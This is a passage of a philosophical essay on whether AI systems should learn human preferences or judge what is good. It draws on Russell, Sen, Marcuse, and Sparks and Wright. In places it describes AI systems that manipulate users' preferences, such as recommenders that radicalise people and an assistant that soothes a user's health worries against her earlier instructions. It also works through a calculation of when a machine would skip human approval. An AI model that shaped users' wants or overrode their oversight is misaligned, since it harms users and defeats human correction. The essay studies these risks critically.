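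The theorem covers only behaviour, not evidence from inside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, although the rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was calculating from the cards or watching Bob. This works only if the observer knows what each part of her reasoning represents, and nobody has labelled which parts of a brain are wants and which are mistakes. A scientist who finds the mechanism behind a smoker's craving, for example, still has to decide whether to count it as part of what the smoker wants or as something that gets in the way.

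The best reply is that modest assumptions may be enough in practice. People are usually fairly good at getting what they want, they plan in similar ways in similar tasks, and they mostly mean what they say. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the result was 86.4% with a starting assumption of near-optimal planning and 2.6% without it. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions, together with enough data, will settle the rest. This is probably right for a machine that helps to build a house or cook a meal, where mistakes such as burning the soup are easy to recognise. The assumptions are weakest where people disagree about whether someone is making a mistake, as with smoking, gambling or working eighty hours a week.

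### Who supplies the assumption

Designers have to supply a model of the human because the data can't determine one. Making the machine uncertain about that model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose they tell it there is a 70% chance that a smoker simply likes smoking and a 30% chance that she has a craving she would rather not have. If both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at 70% and 30% however long the machine watches. When the machine acts on its average estimate, its decision will depend partly on numbers the designers chose.

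Inverse reinforcement learning lets a machine learn many preferences that nobody listed, so designers can leave out much of what Russell thought they would specify wrongly. But they still have to define what counts as a mistake, and if they count a smoker's craving as one, they have decided part of what she wants.

None of these researchers mentions Horkheimer, but a reader of his could apply his charge about given ends here. The machine doesn't judge whether the craving should count among the smoker's ends. The answer comes from a human model that engineers may have chosen because it handles noise well and is easy to compute. The standard Boltzmann model implies that she most wants whatever she does most often. A better model would make fewer such errors, but somebody would still have to argue for it on grounds other than how well it predicts her behaviour.

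## Do people's choices reveal their values?

Even a machine that overcame these difficulties and knew exactly what each person prefers might not know what she values. It could rank any set of options as she would and predict her choice, but people also choose out of ignorance or duty, and hardship and advertising can shape what they want.

### Preference as a pattern of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study what people buy without making claims about what goes on in their minds. Economists had explained purchases by utility, which nobody could observe, but Samuelson started from the purchases themselves. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson's main condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never buys the rejected basket when she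 could afford the one she chose before.

For example, if bread costs £2 and cheese £4, a shopper might spend £16 on two loaves and three cheeses. She could have bought six loaves and one cheese for the same money. If cheese falls to £2 the next week and she spends £14 on six loaves and one cheese, she breaks the condition, because her earlier basket would then have cost only £10. If more food is always better for her, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

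Economists have held a modest version of this idea, in which choices are evidence of preferences, and a strict one, in which a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. The strict version makes claims about preferences easy to test, but it leaves no way to ask whether someone chose what she really preferred. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) criticized definitions of this kind, using the example of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that "length" means only the set of operations used to measure it. Marcuse connected this approach, and behaviourism in the social sciences, with a society that rejects aspirations beyond what already exists or restates them in familiar terms.

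*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces much of AI research, including inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF, back to the economists' approach. Many designers of recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

### Belief and commitment

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believed. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who knew she was alive, and assumed Romeo knew it too, would conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. Hausman still uses preferences to explain choices, but only in combination with beliefs. He understands a person's preferences as her overall ranking of the alternatives, taking into account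 everything she cares about.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that people don't always choose what is best for themselves. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between sympathy and commitment. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, you feel sympathy, and the torture affects your own welfare. If you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, you have a commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Much of traditional economics had treated the two as identical.

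Suppose two people each give £50 a month to a campaign against torture, one from sympathy and one from commitment. Their bank records are the same. A machine designed to make donors feel better at the lowest cost could cancel both donations and hide all news about torture. The sympathetic donor might well feel better, but the committed donor would no longer be helping to fight torture, which was her only aim.

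Sen's example shows that a choice may not reveal what is good for the person choosing. But a commitment can still be a preference, because Hausman's overall ranking can include it. The committed donor ranks less torture above £50 of her own. If preferences include commitments, though, a machine that satisfies someone's preferences won't always make her better off.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related distinction between preferences about one's own welfare and preferences that take everything into account. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but not whether they think such a model would be fair to authors.

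### What Russell means by preferences

Russell's theory avoids much of this. In *Human Compatible* he treats simple choices as indirect evidence of preferences, not as the preferences themselves. One of his examples is a girl leaving school who has to choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner. She may not know how much she would mind coal dust, can't work out where each career would lead, and has no idea whether the local mine will stay open. Her choice would be weak evidence of how she wants to live.

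Russell defines preferences by a thought experiment. A person watches two films, each showing a future life she might lead in enough detail to amount to living it, and then says which she prefers. Romeo, for example, would see Juliet wake up. Russell still connects preference to choice, since he thinks a preference that could not affect any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless. But this is a far weaker claim than saying that people prefer whatever they choose.

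The films suit Sen's committed donor less well, because they show only what she would experience, and she may care about prisoners she will never hear of. But Russell also writes that preferences cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so his definition can include her commitment even if the film doesn't show it.

He also considers people whose choices conflict with their own experience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had volunteers hold a hand in cold water in two separate trials. One lasted 60 seconds at 14°C, and the other lasted 60 seconds at 14°C followed by 30 seconds at 15°C. When he asked which they would repeat, most chose the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst moment and the last moment, and mostly neglect how long an experience lasted.

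Russell answers that no law requires people to rank experiences by adding up how each moment felt. Someone may prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, even though the total is lower. This is convincing for a wedding day that someone remembers with pleasure for years, but less so for the cold-water experiment, where the volunteers seem to have accepted extra discomfort because they misjudged the experience as a whole.

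Russell doesn't want designers to decide what is good for people. He calls "putting in values" the mistake he is trying to prevent, because designers would probably get the values wrong and the result could be catastrophic. He would have machines learn a separate model for each person of which life she would prefer. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, reports an exchange in which he argued that people will never agree on a single conception of the good life. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field wanted to install one. An AI that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would act on communitarian preferences where its actions affected only communitarians, and on individualist ones where they affected only individualists.

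In the same exchange, Russell said that if someone's religious belief requires killing another person, that person's right to life trumps it "every time". Adding up utilities doesn't guarantee this, because the total could favour the killing if enough believers wanted it strongly enough. To protect the victim every time, designers would have to add a rule or limit how much such a belief can count, and Russell mentions an upper bound on its weight. The bound is reasonable, but a machine couldn't learn it just by adding up what people want.

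### Wanting what one can get

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe people who unconsciously adjust their wants to what they can get. If welfare means getting what you want, the fox loses nothing when someone fences off the grapes, because he no longer wants them. Elster thought this was a reason to doubt that theory of welfare, and that fencing off the grapes still needed to be justified.

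He distinguished such adjustment from learning. Someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country has learned from experience, and she won't change her mind simply because a flat in the city becomes available. The fox only adjusted to what it could reach, so it would probably want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied a similar idea to severe deprivation. Sen discussed a 1944 survey, taken after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who hadn't thought of their lack of clean water as an injustice until a government programme encouraged them to expect better.

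Suppose a household assistant serves a woman whose family has never allowed her to take a job. She prefers to stay at home, acts accordingly, and says so when asked. The assistant infers this preference perfectly and helps her run the house. Another woman, who has had every opportunity to work, may prefer the same life and make the same choices. If the assistant serves both women in the same way, it treats the prohibition by the first woman's family as if it were her own wish.

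Russell's film comparison doesn't distinguish the two women. He writes that a person's preference between the films exists "based on who you are now", so the woman whose family restricts her would watch them as someone shaped by that restriction. She might find a film about an independent life frightening or improper. Full information would correct her mistakes about what such a life is like, but she might still judge it by standards she learned at home.

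Adapting to circumstances isn't always a loss. If a runner loses a leg and comes to love swimming, she has adapted to what she can do, but it would be absurd to tell her that she doesn't really enjoy it. An outsider who dismisses a poor woman's stated wishes as adaptation may also be wrong, because she may want many other things and have correctly judged that asking for them is dangerous. The objection therefore gives a machine a reason to doubt some preferences, but doesn't justify replacing them.

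### False needs

Marcuse gave the Frankfurt School's own form of the objection. He held that society has always shaped human needs beyond the biological level, so he couldn't call a need false just because society had shaped it. False needs are the ones that particular social interests impose on people in order to repress them, and that perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He put most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest in this category. His argument has four steps:

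1. Powerful interests implant needs that help to keep the existing society going.
2. People come to identify with these needs and enjoy satisfying them.
3. Their enjoyment prevents them from recognizing what is wrong with society and how they might change it.
4. So a person may wholeheartedly endorse a need, and be happy when she satisfies it, without its being her own or worth preserving.

Marcuse thought that only the vital needs, for food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. His argument also applies to machines that learn preferences, though he wasn't writing about them. If he is right, a machine that gave people exactly what they want would help keep them unfree, and might do so more efficiently than any advertiser.

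Marcuse offers little evidence for the third step. He observes that a worker and his boss may enjoy the same television programme and visit the same resorts, and concludes that the worker has absorbed needs that serve the established order. But they may both enjoy the programme simply because it is good. If the worker said he was content, this would not easily prove Marcuse wrong, because Marcuse called such contentment "euphoria in unhappiness" and could take it as a sign of how well the controls worked.

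Marcuse saw that somebody would have to decide which needs are false, and asked, "What tribunal can possibly claim the authority of decision?" He answered that individuals must decide for themselves, but only "in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. As long as others manipulate and indoctrinate them, their answer isn't their own. He also called any tribunal that tried to decide for them reprehensible, which leaves nobody in a position to decide now. Marcuse admitted the difficulty, asking how people who have been so effectively dominated could create the conditions of their own freedom.

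He did suggest a standard, the optimal development of all individuals through the optimal use of the available resources, and added that the resources are "calculable". This standard is surprisingly close to the calculating reason he criticized. It also leaves open what counts as a person's optimal development, which people would disagree about.

A machine that ignored needs it classified as false would be the kind of tribunal Marcuse condemned, applying rules its designers wrote, but serving every need as it found it would reinforce the false ones. More modestly, the household assistant could tell the woman about evening classes, help her attend if she likes, and see whether her wants change once attending is a real option. This is close to Elster's idea of lowering the branch, and it doesn't require the designers to list false needs. They would still have to decide which options the assistant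 should mention, how often, and what it should do if her family objects.

### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to what they call the preferentist approach, which bases alignment on preferences. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People usually construct their preferences by weighing values such as honesty, beauty or health against each other in a particular situation. Two customers may both avoid a cheap phone, one because it is ugly and the other because the manufacturer mistreats its workers. If the manufacturer changes the design, only one of them has a reason to buy it, and a machine couldn't predict which from their purchases alone.

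They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each of her values, tries to combine these evaluations into a ranking, and then decides. The second stage can fail. In one of their examples, a person can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to determine which is better, but she will still either stay or go. A machine that infers a preference from every choice will then attribute to her a preference she never had.

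Russell could reply that a complete ranking of future lives would already include both phones and both customers' reactions to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that such a ranking would be impossibly long and would give little guidance in new situations. This is a good practical argument for learning people's reasons, but it applies less to a machine that already knows their preferences perfectly. The emigrant is a harder case, because a machine that knew her preferences perfectly would know that she has none between the two countries. The basic assistance game can't represent this, since it gives every outcome a number.

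They also criticize expected utility theory on grounds close to Horkheimer's, though their argument comes from AI research and decision theory, not the Frankfurt School. Borrowing Weber's terms, they call it a theory of instrumental rationality and not of value rationality, because it explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences to have. Weber's value-rational action required only conviction, however, so the element they find missing is closer to substantive reason.

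Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align a machine with the standards appropriate to its role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate. They suggest that a good assistant wouldn't presume to know what a user wants. When her options were incomparable, it would help her make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It would give her values priority over a passing request, and it might refuse to help her harm others. They point out that developers already do something similar. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it, so their ratings teach the model a standard even when developers call them preferences.

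Aligning an assistant with agreed standards handles a vengeful user better than preference satisfaction does. It handles adaptation less well, because people's circumstances also influence the standards they agree on. A community that expects women to stay at home may agree that a good assistant doesn't unsettle them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. A negotiation that included the women would be fairer, but they might bring the expectations their community had taught them.

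### From what people do to what a machine should do

Spizzirri objects more generally that a record of someone's choice doesn't show why they made it. The person may have acted on a deep moral commitment or a whim, wanted to fit in, misunderstood the options, or tried to influence the machine. He argues that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games treat such descriptions of behaviour as norms for the machine, and that this derives an "ought" from an "is", the step Hume questioned, while presenting it as a modelling choice.

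This isn't quite fair to Russell. His first principle, that machines should realize human preferences, is already a norm, and behaviour only provides the facts needed to apply it. A doctor who believes she should relieve pain, and asks a patient where it hurts, hasn't derived an "ought" from an "is". Spizzirri anticipates this reply and answers that designers have then assumed a norm instead of deriving it, and that treating people's values as a utility function is part of that assumption.

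He is right about this, but the assumption isn't a logical error, because any machine that acts for people needs some norm that its data can't supply. The dispute is about whether Russell chose a good norm. Spizzirri's earlier point, that doubting which utility function a person has is different from doubting that she has one, is a stronger objection to perfect inference. Someone like the emigrant has no utility function for the machine to find.

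### Machines that change what people want

A machine can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Russell's main example in *Human Compatible* is the algorithm that selects social media content to maximize clicks. It can get clicks by showing people what they like, but it can get more by making them more predictable, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, while *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism. The cautious claim is better supported, because Russell's argument shows that the incentive exists but not how much it has changed politics.

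*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops the basic assistance game's assumption that preferences never change. In its model, a person's cognitive state at each step, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how she evaluates what happens. The machine's action affects both the world and her next cognitive state.

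In one example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would hate it, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further exposure at 100. If leaving the original Bob alone is worth 0, ten steps produce these totals:

| | By Bob's original preferences | By his preferences at each step |
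|---|---|---|
| Always leave him alone | 0 | 0 |
| Always show him conspiracy theories | −1,000 | 800 |

A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he goes along will convert him whenever there are more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. Better inference doesn't help, because even a machine with precise knowledge of what Bob wants now and what he would want after his conversion would still have to choose which to serve.

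Always serving Bob's original preferences also has a drawback. If he were a conspiracy theorist when the machine first learned what he wanted, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging those patterns, although he would have come to question them. The researchers compared eight possible objectives for a machine whose actions can change people's preferences, and found flaws in all of them. Some led to influence that people would object to, and others were so cautious that in many settings the machine could do nothing.

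They also point out that the same table of numbers can describe influence that looks desirable. Suppose the machine gives a child piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. Most people would approve. We distinguish the lessons from the conspiracy theories by judging what is worth coming to want, and the reward functions don't contain that judgment.

### Which changes would people accept?

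Russell thinks any useful robot will affect people's preferences, so machines can't simply leave them alone. In *Human Compatible* he distinguishes learning about one's preferences from changing them. For example, he has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, and trying it would show him a preference he already had. When preferences do change, it is unclear which ones should count. Russell illustrates this problem with the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, which Horkheimer and Adorno use for a different purpose. Odysseus told his sailors in advance to ignore whatever he asked for during the song, and Russell asks whether they should obey the earlier Odysseus or the later one.

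Like the sailors, the assistant in another example from Carroll and colleagues has clear instructions. Alice, who has health problems, tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, but the assistant's method would have horrified her at the start.

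Russell proposes that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences should change. Many people think they might come to want better things by travelling, joining a community that debates moral traditions, or reflecting alone, but few expect this from hitting themselves on the head. He calls processes such as travel "preference-neutral" when nobody expects them to push a person's preferences in a particular direction, though he admits that some will strongly disagree with that description. He finds it tempting to engineer whole populations to be less sadistic and envious, but urges extreme caution.

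A machine that respected meta-preferences would at least avoid secret manipulation, since hardly anyone approves of it. But Spizzirri objects that meta-preferences are themselves values and conflict as other values do. They can also adapt to circumstances. A woman whose family taught her to distrust travel and debate, for example, may disapprove of the processes most likely to change her mind.

Even open consent may not show that a system respects people's agency. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that builds an emotional rapport with its users. It cultivates their trust because trusting users are easier to assist, and that trust leads them to approve actions they would otherwise have refused. Nobody has coerced them, and each approval is sincere. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. A measure of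 how well a system satisfies expressed preferences therefore can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want.

Hausman's objection would be answered if a machine could infer people's beliefs as well as their preferences perfectly, and Russell's definition of preferences is broad enough to include Sen's commitments. Neither point answers the objections about where preferences come from. Marcuse's is the least useful to a designer, because he condemns many wants but gives nobody the authority to sort them. Adaptation to deprivation is easier to investigate, since one can offer people new options and see what changes. Manipulation by the machine is the most urgent concern, because the machine could correctly infer preferences that it had itself shaped.

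Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change. A good piano teacher doesn't need such a theory, but she needs some idea of why playing the piano is worth a child's effort, and she couldn't get that idea just by recording what the child wants before and after the lessons.

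## Should a machine reason about whether ends are good?

Russell's machine only learns what people want and helps them get it, so it acts without any understanding of why anything is worth doing. Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks, philosophers at California Polytechnic State University, think a machine should also judge whether a thing is worth wanting.

### How far Russell retreats

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) credit Russell with "an important retreat from purely instrumental notions of rational agency." His machine must reason about ends to work out which to pursue, but it considers only whether people have them. Wright and Sparks object that doing what people want is sometimes not especially good, as Russell himself recognizes. They want machines that respond to normative reasons, meaning considerations that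 count for or against adopting an aim. Their objection is close to Horkheimer's criticism of reasoning that takes ends as given, though they draw on Aristotle rather than the Frankfurt School.

Wright and Sparks also deny that a machine that found ingenious means to pointless ends would really be intelligent. It would count as intelligent under the standard model, and under Russell's too if people wanted those ends. As with Leslie's complaint about the robot and the cat, refusing to call the machine intelligent makes it no less capable. Wright and Sparks's other claim, that building such machines isn't necessarily progress, doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined.

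They agree with Russell that uncertainty about ends is essential, but think its role in his theory is ad hoc and that he leaves unclear what kind of uncertainty a machine needs. They argue that a machine that responded to normative reasons would make both points clear. For example, if Russell's machine had learned a woman's preferences completely, it would have nothing left to ask her, while a machine that wanted to know what is good for her would still have that question to answer.

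### What Aristotle meant about ends

In a companion paper in *Human-Centered AI*, Sparks and Wright (2023) compare two models of the person the machine is trying to help. In the economic model, which they attribute to Russell, a rational person has stable and coherent preferences over possible future lives and takes the means to her ends. Her ends can be imprudent or immoral as long as they fit together. In the Aristotelian model, a rational person also chooses good ends. Sparks and Wright claim that designers should take account of what the economic model leaves out, but not that the Aristotelian model is better overall.

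Sparks and Wright think Russell misreads Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aristotle also wrote that a good deliberator aims at the best good a human being can achieve, so he can't have thought that any end would do. On their reading, a good deliberator looks for the actions that make up an end, not just for whatever would cause it. An orator who wins over an audience by lying has caused agreement, but he hasn't persuaded them well. Sparks and Wright use Aristotle's comparison with a geometer who wants to draw a square inside a circle. Each step has to be a proper geometrical construction, so she can't use just any trick that produces the right shape. If the figure can't be constructed, there are no such steps to find. In the same way, they argue, nobody can deliberate well towards a bad end. Sade's Juliette, who plans her crimes carefully, would on this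 view not be deliberating well.

### Ebenezer and Sherlock

Sparks and Wright test the two models on a man called Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money. He works tirelessly and neglects his relationships and every other interest, which is consistent with preferring money to all of them.

If a man wanted to get richer, a machine using the economic model would check carefully that he wasn't deluded or mistaken about what he wanted. If it found no sign of this, it would help him. A machine using the Aristotelian model would conclude that he was pursuing the wrong end. It would take his true objective to be wealth in Aristotle's sense, which is the right amount of money, handled in the right way and compatible with the rest of a good life.

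Sparks and Wright admit that it is odd to say a man's true aim is something he plainly doesn't want. They therefore separate interpreting what a person wants from deciding how to help. Ebenezer may have complete authority over what he wants, but not over how to help him. Russell accepts something similar when he rejects machines that are loyal to one user, because they might help that user harm others. Sparks and Wright add that whole societies can prefer bad ends. If everyone in the world, including the slaves, thought slavery permissible, it would still be wrong, and a machine that judged only by preferences would have no grounds for refusing to help run it.

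Their second case is Sherlock, an addict who keeps using a drug against his own better judgment. He knows that it harms him. No overwhelming desire or outside force compels him, so his use is voluntary. The economic machine has to decide what he really prefers. It might go by what he says and help him quit, or go by what he does and help him come to terms with the habit. The Aristotelian machine would see weakness of will, which Aristotle called *akrasia*. It would take Sherlock's considered judgment as his aim and help him act on it.

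As the smoker example showed, behaviour alone can't separate a preference from a craving. The Aristotelian model deals with this by assuming that when a person's judgment and actions conflict, her judgment reveals her aim. Armstrong and Mindermann said that assumptions of this kind must come from outside the data. This one seems right for Sherlock but wrong for a woman who was brought up to believe that dancing is sinful, and who keeps going to dances and despises herself for it. To treat her differently from Sherlock, the machine needs a view about whether dancing is bad for her.

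### Why second-order preferences don't settle it

An economist might say that Sherlock has a first-order preference for the drug and a second-order preference not to want it. The machine could then help him overcome his desire for the drug. Sen suggested using preferences about preferences to describe weakness of will, and Russell's idea of meta-preferences is related.

Sparks and Wright answer that nothing in the economic model gives priority to the second-order preference. Under that model only the inconsistency is irrational, and the machine could remove it by changing either preference. It could help Sherlock stop using the drug or stop minding that he uses it. They also describe Carnegie, who gives large sums to charity because he believes he should, although parting with the money pains him. The Aristotelian machine would help him enjoy giving, while the economic machine might find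 nothing to correct, or might just as well talk him out of his belief.

Russell has a better answer to the Sherlock case than this suggests. If Sherlock watched Russell's two films, one of his life with the drug and one of his life without it, he would presumably choose the life without it. What he does tonight is only weak evidence of which life he prefers. This reply doesn't rely on second-order preferences, but it may fail if Sherlock watches the films during a craving.

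Ebenezer is the harder case for Russell because the reply doesn't help with him. He would watch both films to the end and choose the money, and he may approve of his own greed at every level of reflection.

### Control, paternalism and disagreement

Sparks and Wright consider several objections to their own approach. The most obvious is that people would lose control of a machine that overrides their choices for their own good. One possible answer is that losing control might not matter if the machine understood the human good better than people do. Some coercion might then be permissible, and Ebenezer might eventually be grateful.

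They prefer to answer instead that people have access to the good and a machine does not. Only someone with courage knows exactly what to do when afraid, and only someone with compassion knows how best to help a person in need. Human feelings are the main evidence about which actions are virtuous, and they are part of what makes those actions virtuous. A machine trying to learn about the human good would therefore have to keep paying attention to people, even foolish ones.

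This answer keeps people in general at the centre, but does less for any particular person. Sparks and Wright say that the machine shouldn't take the behaviour or beliefs of obviously vicious, weak-willed or thoughtless people to show what is good for them. Somebody has to decide who these people are, and if the machine decides, Ebenezer loses control of it.

The objection from paternalism takes two forms. The first is that people have a right to decide what is good for them even when they are wrong. On this view, any coercive interference with Sherlock requires his actual consent, not just the consent he would give if he were fully rational. The second, based on pluralism, is that an Aristotelian machine might impose its own complete view of the good on people. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, because the questions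 are hard to judge. Knowing this, they don't impose their own complete views of the good on each other.

Sparks and Wright first reply that nobody wants a machine that assists with harmful ends, so a machine needs some conception of the good. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that machines also need one because they will sometimes have to make sound decisions in situations nobody foresaw, when people have given no instructions and formed no clear intentions.

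But Sparks and Wright concede that their reply is insufficient, because a much thinner conception might work. A machine could follow John Stuart Mill and defer to people's decisions about what is good unless those decisions would harm others, where harm means damage to interests that rights protect. They say a thin version of Aristotelianism might also work, but that it might differ little from Mill's liberalism.

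This is a large concession, because a machine following Mill would help Ebenezer as long as nobody else suffered. The thin version therefore gives up the case that most clearly set the Aristotelian model apart. It is also fairly close to the view of Russell, who already wants to limit how much a wish to kill someone can count.

The argument about paternalism also depends on what the machine does with its judgment. If Ebenezer's assistant declines to work on one more deal, he loses very little as long as he can hire another, but if every assistant on the market has the same design, the refusal amounts to a ban. An assistant could also tell him that it thinks he is wasting his life and then do as he asks. This respects his right to decide and, unlike silent obedience, gives him something to think about.

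### Could a machine learn what is good?

The Aristotelian machine has a harder learning problem than one built on the economic model, because it has to learn both what people choose and how the things they choose contribute to a good life. Sparks and Wright acknowledge that inferring objectively good ends from behaviour looks less secure than inferring preferences. They answer that difficulty alone isn't an objection, and that the economic model appeals to researchers partly because it has a formal apparatus, which nobody has yet built for Aristotle's model.

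Programmers could have the machine copy people they consider wise. The machine wouldn't need to know why those people's actions were good. But the programmers might choose the wrong people, or too few, which would bring back the problem of specifying an objective correctly.

*Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that engineers could tell whether a machine has normative commitments without speculating about its mental states. According to the paper, the machine needs a "meta-reflective capacity" toward an aim, which is the ability to keep performing optimally relative to its constraints as they change. This gives engineers something definite to build. But a machine could have this capacity toward making Ebenezer rich, so having it doesn't show that the machine can tell a good aim from a bad one.

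Aristotle can also support a less ambitious view of machines. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats an AI system as a complex artefact whose ends are imposed from outside. It treats the system's instrumental goals as structural features of those ends, and argues that people should expect to manage these goals rather than eliminate them. If that is right, a machine's concern for the human good would be one more end that its makers had imposed.

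### Can reason set ends at all?

David Hume held that reason discovers facts and finds means, while the passions supply the ends. He wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger isn't contrary to reason. On this view, Ebenezer's tastes are unusual, but a machine that examined his ends would find no mistake of reason in them. If it overruled him, it would be applying other people's wants, probably those of its designers. A follower of Hume could therefore defend Russell by saying that reason can do no more than serve people's preferences while uncertain what those preferences are.

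*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom on Hume's side because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and contrasts them with the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that a capacity for instrumental reason might lead to real moral insight. If Parfit and Singer are right, a very capable machine might realize on its own that Ebenezer is wasting his life. Designers would be unwise to depend on this hope, even if it is reasonable.

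Wright and Sparks assume that there are normative reasons, without refuting Hume. Philosophers have argued since Hume's time about whether such reasons exist, and haven't settled it. Wright and Sparks accuse AI researchers of repeating the mistake of many twentieth-century economists, psychologists and legal theorists, who proposed "objectionably reductive analyses of normative concepts".

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. A follower of Hume can still criticize an end that rests on a false belief or conflicts with something else the person wants. A real miser probably underestimates how lonely he will be, and probably cares about somebody. Sparks and Wright's example works because they stipulate that Ebenezer is fully consistent, which few real people are.

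### A machine with its own view of the good

Russell rejects machines that act on their own conception of the good mainly for safety reasons. Such a machine has an objective that people didn't choose and may be unable to correct, which is the danger his proposal was meant to remove.

Wright and Sparks could reply that a machine uncertain about the good also has a reason to consult people, since people know something about it. The reasoning of the off-switch game applies here too, but the incentive to defer is weaker. In the earlier example of a plan with a 1% chance of disaster, the machine waits for approval only if people's answers mislead it less than about 18% of the time.

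Suppose that the owner's answer misreports what she wants 2% of the time. A machine that serves her wants will wait. A second machine serves her good instead, and believes that what she wants differs from what is good for her in one case out of five. Her answer misleads this machine when exactly one of the two errors occurs:

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.212

That is about 21%, so the second machine carries out the plan without waiting. The less reliable it rates her judgment, the less it defers to her. People are usually the best authorities on what they want, which gives Russell's machine a fairly lasting reason to consult them. They are less clearly the best authorities on what is good, and a capable machine could easily come to rate its own judgment above theirs.

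Wright and Sparks disagree with Russell about safety. They believe nobody can solve the control problem while machines reason only instrumentally. Both sides fear a powerful machine pursuing a bad end. Russell expects the bad end to come from the machine's own judgment or from a designer's attempt to write down what is good, while Wright and Sparks expect it to come from people. Designers could try to guard against both sources by letting the machine use its judgment of the good to decline tasks or argue against them, but never to act over a person's objection. The machine would then need to be able to argue honestly.

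### Habermas on the critics' own standpoint

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought that people judge ends by arguing about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he was Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt for three years in the 1950s, until Horkheimer, who considered him a dangerous Marxist, effectively forced him out. They soon made peace, and Habermas later succeeded Horkheimer as professor.

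Habermas came to believe that his predecessors Horkheimer and Adorno had developed a critique of reason that undermined itself. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), he explains that earlier Marxist critics had held society to its own ideals. They could point out, for example, that a class that preached the general interest was serving its own. By the 1940s Horkheimer and Adorno had begun to suspect the ideals too, and then reason itself, which they thought had become indistinguishable from power. But a critic has to use reason to show that reason has lost its critical force. Habermas calls this a performative contradiction, meaning that the act of making the claim conflicts with the claim itself. To explain how all rational standards became corrupt, Horkheimer and Adorno would have to "leave at least one rational criterion intact".

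Adorno knew about the contradiction and accepted it, rejecting particular falsehoods one by one without offering a general theory. Habermas replied that this makes sense only if the contradiction is inescapable, and he thought it wasn't. He argued that Horkheimer and Adorno had given in to scepticism about reason without examining the reasons to doubt that scepticism. He also thought they had overlooked much of the reason in modern life, including the sciences' reflection on their own methods and the universal principles built into constitutional government.

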